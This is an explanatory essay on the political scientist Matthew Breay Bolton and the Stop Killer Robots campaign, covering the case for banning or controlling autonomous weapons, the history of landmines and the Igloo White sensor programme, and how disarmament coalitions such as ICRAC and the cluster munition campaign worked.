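# Matthew Breay Bolton on the Stop Killer Robots campaign and its strategy

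## Bolton, the campaign and the demand for a ban

Matthew Breay Bolton is a political scientist at Pace University in New York City who studies how governments and activists make rules about weapons. He has also spent much of his career pushing for such rules. He helped start Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, and has since written about it as a scholar.

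Bolton worked on landmines before he worked on killer robots. He took his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2009 with research on the politics of foreign aid for mine clearance in Afghanistan, Bosnia and Sudan. According to his biography at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), he has worked in 16 countries as an academic, an aid worker and a freelance journalist. ICRAC is a group of academics formed in 2009 (not the ICRC, the Red Cross committee). Bolton was its membership secretary from 2012 to 2019, and from 2012 to 2016 he was also a policy adviser to Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law. He is now a professor and interim head of department at Pace University, where he co-directs the International Disarmament Institute. He has also worked on nuclear weapons. He belonged to the team of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons,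 which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, and most of his publications since 2021 on Pace's *Matthew Bolton* page concern nuclear weapons.

### What the coalition is and what it asks for

Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and five other NGOs founded Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, according to its *Campaigner's Kit* (2019, updated 2020). The founders met in New York, and many of them had already worked together against landmines and cluster munitions, according to Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious*. The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The day before, 60 people from 33 NGOs held a planning conference, according to its launch statement. Not all of those NGOs were members. The campaign had 22 member NGOs in ten countries, according to its New Zealand release, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, published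 by Scoop. Stop Killer Robots now has more than 300 member organisations and is present in over 70 countries. A steering committee of NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Article 36 and ICRAC, leads it.

An autonomous weapon, or "killer robot", is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, defined it in almost the same words in his April 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. A drone whose pilot picks the target from a distant base does not meet this definition.

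At its launch the coalition wanted a treaty and national laws to ban the development, production and use of these weapons. It wanted the ban to be pre-emptive, agreed before the weapons were in wide use, as governments had done with blinding lasers. The argument for hurrying was partly about arms races and partly about sunk costs. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted a ban before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine" made the weapons impossible to stop.

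Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen of Harvard Law School set out the legal case in the *Campaigner's Kit*. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Where fighters wear no uniform, that can depend on a person's tone of voice or body language, which Docherty and Griechen expect machines to read badly. An attacker must also weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, as a reasonable commander would, and they doubt that programmers can make that judgment in advance for every situation. It is also unclear who would answer for an unlawful killing, since a machine has no criminal intent and a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Better machines could weaken the arguments about distinguishing and weighing, which are predictions about technology, but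 the argument about accountability would still hold.

The coalition also states its aim positively, as keeping "meaningful human control" over weapons, which means that a person with enough information, time and power to intervene controls each use of force. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. Article 36 at first explained it mainly by what it rules out. In *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), the organisation argued that a human order to deploy a system would not count as meaningful control if the system then selected and attacked individual targets on its own.

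Human Rights Watch (2015) told diplomats in Geneva that the two demands were the same: "if you require meaningful human control, you are banning fully autonomous weapons." That holds if "fully autonomous" means "without meaningful human control". On Heyns's definition, however, a weapon can be autonomous and still be under human control. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea has activated a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, but the officer arguably still controls it. A treaty that bans autonomy might therefore cover different weapons from a treaty that requires control. The coalition's wording has moved towards control. On its website, Stop Killer Robots now asks for international rules that would keep people in control of force when weapons have autonomous functions, and its summary of its aim no longer includes the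 word "ban".

Bolton and his colleagues place all this within humanitarian disarmament, which means making weapons law to prevent and repair harm to people rather than to balance the power of states. Bolton summarised this approach in October 2013, when he spoke for Article 36 and other NGOs to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to ICRAC, he called for disarmament "driven by the needs and rights of people most affected by armed violence", rather than by the discretion of the states and organisations most responsible for that violence. In the speech, which 11 organisations endorsed, he also objected to the abuse of the consensus rule in disarmament forums.

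The consensus rule matters because it governs the main talks on autonomous weapons. These take place in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. A proposal fails if any state objects, so a single government can block all the others, even if it is building the weapons under discussion. The General Assembly, by contrast, votes. In 2024 its First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. Under consensus, any one of the three states that voted against the resolution could have blocked it. The usual reason for staying in the CCW is that the major military powers take part in it. Campaigners reply that the landmine and cluster munition bans came from governments that left the CCW and negotiated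 elsewhere.

### The advocacy of 2012 and 2013

Bolton was arguing for a ban before the coalition existed. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 published *Ban autonomous armed robots*, a short appeal he wrote with Moyes and Thomas Nash, the organisation's director. (A Red Cross teaching case by Bobillier reprints part of it.) The appeal begins with the bans on biological and chemical weapons, which the three writers take as proof that states already regard some weapons as unacceptable, and then turns to landmines. A mine goes off when someone comes near it or steps on it, so it can rarely distinguish a soldier from a civilian. In their view, an armed robot that fires at a shape on an infrared sensor is far more complicated but, like a mine, responds to a signal with automatic violence, which they call "killing by machine".

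From there they propose a red line at fully autonomous targeting, drawn "across the board", from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems under development. This breadth prevents a state from escaping the ban by calling its weapon simple, but it also creates difficulties. Anti-vehicle mines were lawful weapons and still are, and a test based only on whether a machine responds to a signal with force would also cover missile defences. They admit that missile defence "and similar contexts" might need separate thought, but they don't elaborate. Such a broad ban is also hard to describe as "pre-emptive", because if an old-fashioned mine already kills by machine, part of what they want to forbid has long been in use.

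Their last reason is that telling soldiers from civilians is a task for human beings, "even if at times it will be imperfect". This reason differs from the others in that it does not depend on machines being bad at the task. Article 36 made that choice deliberately, or at least defended it soon afterwards, when it warned in *Killer robots debate gets serious* against resting the opposition too heavily on claims about what robots could or could not do in future. But someone who thinks a machine might one day make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier will find little in the argument beyond a conviction about who should decide.

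Bolton's curriculum vitae describes the appeal as the first call by an NGO for a ban, and Article 36 has said the same more than once. ICRAC had existed since 2009, however, and by Article 36's own account ICRAC's founders set it up to push for a prohibition on armed autonomous systems. In November 2013 Bolton himself introduced ICRAC to diplomats as a "founding NGO member" of the campaign and said that ICRAC had urged discussion of a prohibition since it was established. Whether Article 36 came first therefore depends on whether ICRAC counts as an NGO, and on whether urging states to discuss a ban is the same as calling for one. Article 36 was early in either case, and the appeal credits the academics who came before it.

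In April 2013, the month of the London launch, Bolton wrote an article for The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, urging a moratorium by the United States and a global ban. Only five months earlier, in November 2012, the Defense Department had issued a directive that called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the policy as generally prohibiting the weapons for five to ten years, with loopholes. Article 36 objected that it did not rule them out permanently. Like Bolton, Heyns was asking governments to adopt national moratoria. A moratorium is a practical goal for a campaigner because one government can declare it alone and no other state can block it.

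Others wanted the moratorium instead of the ban. The roboticist Ronald Arkin told the BBC that it made more sense to hold off "until we can do it right", as quoted in Georgia Tech's *Beware of Killer Robots, Rights Group Says* (2013). Arkin's moratorium would end once the machines were good enough. Bolton and his 2012 co-authors see no such end point, because they hold that the decision to kill belongs to people however well a machine performs.

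On 14 November 2013 Bolton addressed the CCW in Geneva on behalf of ICRAC. It was the group's first statement in an official diplomatic forum, and ICRAC published the text. Much of the statement concerned the group's credentials. Bolton told delegates that more than 80 per cent of ICRAC's members held doctorates or law degrees, and he offered the group's technical help. He cited a call for a ban, signed by more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and other specialists from 37 countries, which was based on the technology's limitations and "unknown future risks". He also raised concerns about human dignity, humanitarian law, arms races and proliferation, and asked that meaningful human control be the cornerstone of any policy.

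The written version went on to criticise the draft mandate for the talks, and these objections are more specific than anything in the appeal of 2012:

- The mandate covered only "lethal" systems. Weapons meant to be less than lethal can still cause unnecessary suffering, and systems that attack only equipment could be destabilising if they interact in unexpected ways.
- It covered only "emerging" technologies, which might discourage states from looking at existing systems that already raise humanitarian questions.
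- It proposed an informal meeting, where a formal Group of Governmental Experts would have shown that states took the matter seriously.
- It allowed three days. ICRAC wanted five.

The next day the parties agreed to meet from 13 to 16 May 2014 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". ICRAC got one more day than the draft had offered, but the word "lethal" stayed. ICRAC still welcomed the 2013 decision, and its chairman, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, called it "the first rung of the international ladder". Bolton's statement had also said that talks need not be confined to the CCW. The meetings were still informal in 2015. Minor (2018) reported in *Drawing a line* that by April 2018 a Group of Governmental Experts was at work and Article 36 was addressing it.

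### An insider's evidence

The Parliament of the World's Religions' biography, *Dr. Matthew Bolton*, calls him a "participant observer" of disarmament talks, including those on military robotics. This is an anthropological term for a researcher who joins in what he studies, and it fits, although Bolton participated much more than most. ICRAC's *The Politics of Killer Robots* described a symposium on robotic weapons that he organised at Pace in June 2013. In April 2015 he again spoke for ICRAC in Geneva, closing its contribution to a week of talks. His book *Political Minefields: The Struggle against Automated Violence* (2020) is a work of scholarship that also served the cause. The list of his posts on ICRAC's *Matthew Bolton* page shows that he announced it there the day before a CCW meeting, under the headline "New Book Shows Catastrophic Folly of Automating Warfare".

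This gave him access that an outside researcher would struggle to get, since he helped draft the coalition's demands and knew the others who did. It also gave him a stake in the outcome. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots awarded him a research grant of $4,000. The sum is small, and he had held his views in public for 13 years by then, so his commitment to the cause probably biases him more than the money does. Bolton is a good witness to what campaigners intended and how they argued among themselves, but when he assesses whether their methods worked, he is judging his own project.

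Bolton's organisations also overlap. *Killer Robots*, a 2013 policy paper by Article 36, states that Article 36 staff belonged to ICRAC. Both groups sit on the coalition's steering committee. Moyes, Bolton's co-author in 2012, later told a UK parliamentary committee that he coordinated Stop Killer Robots. Matching accounts of an event from Bolton, Article 36 and ICRAC are therefore closer to one source than to three.

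Some of Bolton's evidence comes from history and field research on mines and their clearance, in countries from Bosnia to Laos, and some from case studies of coalitions he took part in. In the rest of his work, he proposes what a treaty should contain. These proposals draw on earlier treaties and have to be judged as arguments.

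## The historical argument from landmines to autonomous weapons

Bolton's main historical work is *Political Minefields* (2020), which runs from landmines and booby traps through cluster munitions and armed drones to autonomous weapons. He treats them all as part of one long effort to kill without being present or taking responsibility. In a summary of the book for ICRAC, he wrote that killer robots come from a "long trend in weapons development of using technology to disembody killing". On this view, a landmine already does much of what the campaign fears, because the soldier who laid it has usually left by the time it explodes and never learns who stepped on it. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, describes autonomous weapons in her foreword as mines "that can follow you, that can fly".

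The book is partly a travelogue. Bolton lived near minefields as an aid worker in Bosnia and Iraq in the early 2000s, and he told Pace University that he later did fieldwork in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia, Croatia, Laos, Sudan, South Sudan and Vietnam. He interviewed deminers, soldiers, mercenaries, diplomats and survivors, including Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had received the Nobel medal on the landmine campaign's behalf. After that interview, Bolton decided to tell the history through people like Channareth. Jeff Abramson, who reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *November 2020 Books of Note*, credited him with keeping "a critical distance" from his own side and taking seriously the dilemmas of frightened belligerents. Bolton's interviews are strong evidence of what mines do to the people who live among them, but judging whether mines worked as weapons requires military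 records.

Bolton's "From Minefields to Minespace" (*Political Geography*, 2015) examines a series of US Army field manuals on landmines, booby traps and improvised explosive devices. He calls his method an "archaeology", a term associated with the philosopher Michel Foucault for reading a body of texts to find the assumptions that made them possible. Manuals suit this method because armies revise them, so a reader can compare how officers thought about the same weapon at different times. The title describes a change from a field with edges towards a space without clear ones. But manuals record an army's instructions, which soldiers don't always follow. The subtitle also describes mines and booby traps as "autonomous killing", which assumes the continuity with robots that a sceptic would want Bolton to prove.

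### El Alamein and the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In 1942, Erwin Rommel's German and Italian troops laid about 500,000 mines at El Alamein in Egypt, in fields up to 8 kilometres deep, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Second Battle of El Alamein*. Bolton writes that Allied troops "just marched through" the minefields, took the casualties and reused the mines they found.

The Allies did get through, and they won the battle, but "just marched" understates the difficulty. *Breaching the Devil's Garden* (Schneck 2005), a US Army study of one New Zealand brigade's sector, describes an enormous effort to clear the mines. The British Eighth Army developed new equipment in the field, including mechanical breaching gear, and ran one of the most intensive mine-clearing training programmes ever conducted by a field army. Even so, sappers on foot with bayonets opened most of the gaps. The National Army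 Museum adds that General Montgomery, having seen how strong the defences were, resisted Churchill's pleas for an early attack. Overcoming the mines, and the guns and troops behind them, took the Allies time and labour, even though these defences did not save Rommel.

A general who wants to keep anti-personnel mines could also cite El Alamein, as an example of how a minefield fares with too few of them. Rommel's supply problems left him short of these mines, and Schneck singles out the shortage as a lesson for American soldiers who were about to lose their own conventional mines. Anti-tank mines usually don't go off under a person's weight, which helps explain how infantry could cross the minefields.

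Bolton's other case is the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. From late 1967 the United States dropped sensors along it in a programme called Igloo White. Some picked up the sound of engines and voices, some picked up ground vibrations, and "people sniffers" detected sweat and urine. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out where a convoy was heading, and strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes.

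According to Bolton, communist soldiers sent animals down the trail, put bags of urine next to the people sniffers and played recorded engine noise beside the microphones, so that American bombs fell on "phantom guerillas". *Igloo White* (2004), published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is sympathetic to the US Air Force, confirms that they used animals and urine. Frogs also set off the seismic sensors, and in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came all the way down the trail undetected.

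It is harder to say how much the programme achieved. The Air Force reported 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71. Senate staff pointed out that this was far more trucks than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had, and the intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. None of the published figures separates trucks found by the sensors from those aircrews found on their own. The magazine concludes that the strikes hit many trucks and that many others got through. This is consistent with Bolton's claim that the sensors did not bring victory, but it does not show that they failed.

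Igloo White was also not an autonomous weapon by the campaign's present definition. Analysts interpreted the signals, an airborne command centre controlled the strikes and aircrews dropped the bombs, although Bolton refers to "computerized bombers". The decoys fooled people, who had little information besides the sensor data. Because humans were involved throughout, the example is weak support for a case against removing them. It is better evidence that human control is of little use without good information.

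Bolton's account of motive only partly fits the case. He quotes General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, on the wish to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". But Westmoreland and the other senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the barrier project that led to Igloo White. Westmoreland objected that people would get through any barrier, however advanced, unless armed troops guarded it. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, pushed the project through with the help of university scientists. He had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam, and the law professor who suggested a barrier to the Pentagon thought it might allow the bombing to stop. The project looks more like an attempt to limit the war than to escape responsibility for it.

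### What the history does for the campaign

Bolton concludes from these cases and his fieldwork that people are too unpredictable and too clever to fit the assumptions that designers program into weapons. The promised victory by remote control never comes, and civilians bear the lasting harm. Mines in Afghanistan maim children decades after the soldiers who laid them left, and farmers in Laos still risk setting off unexploded bomblets when they plough.

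This history is useful to a campaign against a weapon that hardly existed when the campaign began. It makes a ban look like the next step in existing law, which is how Bolton and colleagues presented it in their 2012 appeal. It also meant that campaigners in 2012 could introduce diplomats to victims such as Channareth, when they could not easily find anyone maimed by an autonomous weapon. His injuries are direct evidence against landmines, but they count against autonomous weapons only as far as the two weapons are alike.

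The history also counters the charge that killer robots are science fiction. Bolton complains that journalists can't resist mentioning the *Terminator* films. Bode and Huelss, who study how weapons change international norms, share this worry and argue that futuristic images distract from the automated features that militaries have already been gradually adding to weapons. The campaign's own name probably adds to this distraction.

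A long trend can also seem unstoppable. Bolton and Cayman Mitchell had already addressed this problem in 2014 in *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, an essay for E-International Relations that contrasts two Greek writers on the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides thought Sparta's fear of Athenian power made the war inevitable, and Bolton and Mitchell see the same fatalism in the claim that democracies must build autonomous weapons before their rivals do. In Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, women from both sides refuse to sleep with men until the fighting stops, and older women seize the Athenian treasury. When the men expect gratitude for protecting the women, Lysistrata replies, in effect, that this protection puts them in danger.

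Bolton and Mitchell argue that "protection" depends on social norms about who needs protecting, from whom, and who gets to decide. They cite the CCW meeting of May 2014, where all 18 invited experts were men. When campaigners asked why, the organisers said there were "no suitable women". In response, 52 men who worked on disarmament pledged to boycott all-male panels on peace and security.

They also claim that academics and activists changed how diplomats saw these weapons. Two physicists had called for a prohibition in 2002, but policymakers took little notice until NGOs adopted the issue a decade later. Twenty states then spoke about it at the Human Rights Council in 2013, and 87 countries attended the 2014 meeting. This timing supports their claim, but they also suggest that the use of military robots in Afghanistan and Iraq, and American killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, may have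 set off the critical debate. The campaign may therefore have directed concern that drones had already created.

The comparison with *Lysistrata* has a weakness when applied to treaties. The strike in the play works because women on both sides join it, but a government that gives up a weapon may have a rival that keeps it.

### Whether newer weapons share the faults of mines

Mines harm civilians because they stay active after the fighting and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. If a newer weapon can switch itself off and recognise its target, much of the case against mines does not apply to it.

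Frank Sauer, a researcher at Bundeswehr University Munich, makes this argument in detail in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024). He denies that a tripwire mine is autonomous, since it is only ever on or off and selects no targets. Some anti-tank mines do select targets, though crudely, and they are legal. The German PARM stands beside a road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its trigger is a fibre-optic cable that a car can cross safely but a tank will compress or break. A heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might also set it off.

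Sauer then imagines a PARM with a thermal camera, a microphone and machine learning. It would fire only at something that matches a particular Russian tank in weight, appearance, sound and heat. Its operators could switch it off remotely. This mine would use more sophisticated autonomy than the old one, but he argues that humans would have more control over it because they could more easily foresee and stop its effects.

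Whether this defeats Bolton's argument depends on the objection to mines. Sauer's mine is an improvement if the objection is that mines kill the wrong people, but it is no better than the old PARM if the objection is that no person decides on the particular attack. Bolton and his 2012 co-authors explicitly included anti-vehicle mines in the ban they wanted. Sauer admits that he has argued against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but replies that armies already accept this practice in anti-tank mines.

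The history does support Bolton's argument about reliability. Sauer concedes that an enemy might trick a mine that relies on computer vision into firing at a minivan, a deception similar to the urine bucket but with worse consequences. Most cluster bomblets were meant to explode when they landed, and Lao farmers live with those that didn't. A promise that a weapon will switch itself off likewise depends on how often that mechanism fails. Sauer asks whether one false alarm in a million would be good enough, or one in ten million, and says that different militaries will probably answer differently.

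He also thinks the landmine ban is the wrong model for a treaty. A mine is an object that a treaty can describe, whereas autonomy is a function that designers can add to many kinds of weapon. He would prefer a binding rule that requires meaningful human control wherever militaries use autonomy. This is close to what the campaign now asks for, so he disagrees with Bolton more about the analogy than about the need for law.

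### The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

The landmine precedent has weakened since Bolton wrote the book. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, citing a growing threat to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to leave early in 2026 (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* notes that Lithuania also left the cluster munition convention in 2025.

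All five withdrawals are now in force. Ukraine, which cannot leave while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, but the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow this. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, so the treaty still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar and Syria had the most casualties, so the European withdrawals do not explain the total.

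According to the European Leadership Network's *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, supporters of withdrawal argue that mines make a small army more powerful, and that obeying the ban leaves a country exposed if its neighbour does not obey it.

Bolton replied in 2025, while the five governments were still preparing to leave, with *Withdrawing from Mine Ban Treaty Would Be a Self-Inflicted Strategic Defeat*, an article in the magazine *Inkstick*. He argued that they were reviving an outdated Soviet doctrine of barrier minefields. Soviet mines did not stop the Afghan rebels, and Iraqi minefields barely delayed the American invasion in 2003. He added that Russia has shown it will accept terrible casualties, so a barrier would probably delay a ground invasion only briefly, and it would do nothing against aircraft or ships. The defenders' own civilians would be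 most at risk. Mines from the Second World War still kill people in North Africa.

Bolton's examples leave out the hardest case for his argument, Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Sauer writes that Russian anti-tank mines played a crucial part in stopping it. Delval and Rogers (2026) add in *Legality and Reality* that mines frighten attackers and slow them down even when they have clearing equipment. A brief delay may be all a defender wants, if it holds a column in place long enough for artillery to hit it. Bolton moves from claiming that mines do not win wars to claiming that they have little military use, but his history supports only the first claim.

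His argument is stronger if the question is what *anti-personnel* mines would add. The treaty never banned the anti-tank mines that Sauer credits in 2023, and Bolton points out that it also permits explosives that a soldier sets off by command. The Stimson Center judged that leaving the treaty was very unlikely to bring a significant military advantage. El Alamein suggests one possible advantage, since anti-personnel mines endanger the sappers who clear anti-tank mines, but a government would have to weigh that against decades of risk to its own farmers.

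The distinction between a mine set off by its victim and a charge set off by a soldier is also the best legal precedent in Bolton's history. Both can kill in the same way, but the Mine Ban Treaty bans only the mine, which kills without a soldier deciding when.

Bolton told Pace University that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had stigmatised the weapons even among governments that refused to sign. American conduct long supported this claim. Abramson reports that the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. But in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the geographic limits on the use of anti-personnel mines and let combatant commanders decide where and when to lay mines that deactivate after a time.

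## Case studies of how campaign coalitions work

Campaigners also learned from the landmine ban how to get a treaty. Bolton has co-written case studies of two coalitions that draw on this experience. One won the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The other is ICRAC, the academics' group within Stop Killer Robots.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

A CCW review conference in 1995 and 1996 revised the rules on mines but did not ban them. According to Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), this weak result led a group of states and NGOs to seek a ban outside the UN. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, announced the talks that became the Ottawa process. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could decide a question. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States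 took part and tried to weaken the text. Governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, after 14 months of negotiation. The treaty bans producing, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. It also requires parties to destroy their stocks, clear mined land and support aid for victims, as Harvard Law School's *Humanitarian Disarmament* (2022) explains.

The cluster munition ban took a similar route. Human Rights Watch called for a global moratorium at a CCW meeting in December 1999, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. By its 2006 review conference, the CCW still had not agreed to negotiate a ban. Sweden presented a declaration in favour of one there, but only 25 states supported it. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo for a meeting in February 2007. It led the talks with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico,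 New Zealand and Peru, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. On 30 May 2008, representatives of 107 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, as the institute's journal, *Disarmament Diplomacy*, reported. Several major users and producers, including China, Russia and the United States, shunned the process.

The campaigners remained interested in the CCW after leaving it. The Acronym Institute credits the Oslo process with prompting the CCW to set up its own expert talks on cluster munitions. In November 2011, small and medium-sized states blocked a CCW proposal on cluster munitions that several major powers wanted. Thomas Nash celebrated the result in *We are all Costa Ricans today* (2011). The consensus rule helped the campaigners that time because it lets a minority block weak agreements as well as strong ones.

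Critics of such breakaway talks say they undermine multilateral diplomacy, in which all states have a seat. The Broker's *Bottom-up arms control* argues that a "coalition of the willing" can strengthen global governance if it works from the bottom up, and cites the landmine ban as an example. Canada and Norway set up their own forum and presented the UN with a finished treaty, which 155 states had joined when the article was written. But a treaty negotiated this way binds only the states that join it, and the heaviest users of a weapon have the most reason to stay out.

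### How states and NGOs divided the work

Bolton and Nash analysed the cluster munition ban in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (2010). They use "middle powers" to mean medium-sized wealthy states. These states represent the coalition in negotiations and provide money and diplomatic support. NGOs do research in affected places, supply technical expertise, lobby governments, mobilise public opinion and attract publicity.

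Other accounts of the ban show this division of labour. According to the Monitor, field research by Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and others was an important basis for efforts to change government policy. *Banning Evil* describes how hundreds of campaigners in Dublin lobbied delegates with policy papers that their coalition had already written. They could do this because friendly governments had called a conference at which a treaty was possible.

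A coalition of this kind has little military or economic power, so it can't force anyone to give up a weapon. Bolton and Nash argue that it is more likely to succeed if it reframes the debate, publishes credible data and uses both private persuasion and the media. They also say it should shift the burden of proof from a weapon's critics to the governments that want to keep it. The coalition works best when officials, politicians and campaigners have strong links at every level.

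Bolton and Nash think NGOs contribute most when they present a united front, the people directly affected drive their work, and they keep some independence from governments and other donors. The last condition is awkward because Bolton and Nash also list funding among the things that states provide. An NGO that depends on a friendly government's money may hesitate to criticise that government for wanting a weaker treaty.

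The definition of a middle power doesn't fit everyone who led the Oslo process. Norway is a medium-sized, wealthy state, but Peru and the Holy See fit that description less well. Perhaps a coalition needs only one or two members who can pay for conferences, while the others contribute votes, regional influence or moral authority.

Nash was personally invested in the campaign. He coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO side of the partnership, and still held that job when the article appeared. When he left, he called it "the most enriching endeavour I have ever undertaken", according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2011). He was well placed to know who asked whom for what, and which arguments campaigners chose. But one successful case can't show that the features he and Bolton identify caused the success, because a failed coalition might have had the same links and good data.

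Margarita Petrova, a political scientist in Barcelona, also concluded that NGOs mattered in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) argues that NGOs brought decisions about the use of force, previously confined to commanders and diplomats, into public debate. She notes that campaigners themselves wrote some of the favourable scholarship on humanitarian disarmament, including a 2016 article by Bolton and Elizabeth Minor on nuclear weapons. Her agreement therefore supports the claim of NGO influence more than another campaigner's account would, although she does not isolate the effect of each tactic that Bolton and Nash recommend.

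### ICRAC's move to the centre of the campaign

In "When Scientists Become Activists", a 2020 book chapter about ICRAC, Bolton and Mitchell discuss the role of academics. They write in the abstract that the group moved quickly from academic obscurity to the centre of a global campaign. Bolton was ICRAC's membership secretary for most of the years they describe.

Their 2014 essay for E-International Relations describes the steps in more detail. Robert Sparrow, Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro wrote early papers rejecting the claim that autonomous weapons could adequately follow the laws of war. They and other scholars later formed ICRAC. By the time ICRAC helped found the coalition, the idea had begun to spread beyond universities. Jody Williams had called for a ban in an intelligence ethics journal in April 2011, and the Red Cross had raised concerns about new weapons technology that year.

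The coalition gives academics similar credit. In Hunt's (2020) kit for campaigners, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the coalition, wrote that roboticists and artificial intelligence experts were the first to raise the alarm.

It is less clear how much ICRAC achieved by itself. In their abstract, Bolton and Mitchell credit ICRAC's "scholar-activists" with persuading diplomats to address their concerns. Rosert and Sauer, who cite the chapter, write that ICRAC raised awareness among experts from 2010 to 2013, but that the issue gained political traction only after Human Rights Watch adopted it. They call Human Rights Watch a "gatekeeper", an established organisation whose choices largely determine which causes get attention. The scholars probably supplied arguments and credibility, and Human Rights Watch supplied contacts and experience. Their effects can't be separated by timing because both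 joined the campaign at about the same time.

Bolton and Mitchell also argue that academic and political work on autonomous weapons "co-constituted" each other, meaning that each helped shape the other. They reject the idea that science and politics were separate, with scientists establishing facts and diplomats then acting on them.

The definition of autonomy is a good example, though the example comes from Rosert and Sauer. Earlier discussions compared machines with people and raised philosophical questions about thought and free will. Delegates in Geneva needed something more practical and converged on the two functions in the campaign's present definition, selecting and attacking targets. This approach first appeared in official US military doctrine, and the campaign and the Red Cross later adopted it.

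Political work also changed ICRAC, according to Bolton and Mitchell. They use the word "gentrification" to describe its shift from a scholarly collective that cared about its own process to a more conventional civil society organisation. A campaign would have reason to encourage this, since coalition members have to agree on a position quickly, while academics are free to disagree in public and take years over a question.

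The loss may be only partial. At the UN in May 2025, Asaro introduced the group as "academics, experts, scholars and researchers" before mentioning that it had co-founded the campaign, according to the text ICRAC (2025) published. A self-description doesn't show how a group makes decisions, and ICRAC is useful to the coalition partly because of its academic credentials. Bolton's verdict on gentrification still deserves some weight because it is mildly unflattering to an organisation he helped to run.

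### The movement's record and its critics

The chapter appeared in *Global Activism and Humanitarian Disarmament* (2020), which Bolton edited with Sarah Njeri and Taylor Benjamin-Britton. The editors credit the humanitarian disarmament movement with bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and with restrictions on the arms trade. They describe it in the abstract of their opening chapter, *Humanitarian Disarmament Movement* (2019), as a loose coalition of small and medium-sized states, humanitarian agencies and advocacy groups. This is the same kind of partnership as in the Oslo process, but on a larger scale.

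The book also covers concerns that humanitarian disarmament may be "piecemeal and depoliticizing", according to its publisher's description. Banning one weapon at a time can leave armies free to kill people with others, and a campaign that treats a weapon as a technical problem may avoid asking why governments go to war. In another chapter, *The Relationship between Humanitarian Disarmament and General and Complete Disarmament*, Plesch and Miletic argue that humanitarian disarmament did not always have such a narrow meaning. They point to the humanitarian motives behind older campaigns for general disarmament.

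Petrova answers the harsher version of this criticism, that weapons bans make the remaining forms of war look legitimate. She argues that NGOs used the military's own legal principles against its practices, and that the resulting treaties restrained American policy and reduced its legitimacy. But she agrees that they did so without fundamentally challenging the laws of war. Whether that is a failure depends on what the campaigners wanted, since someone trying to stop children from stepping on mines has less reason to care whether the treaty also transforms world politics.

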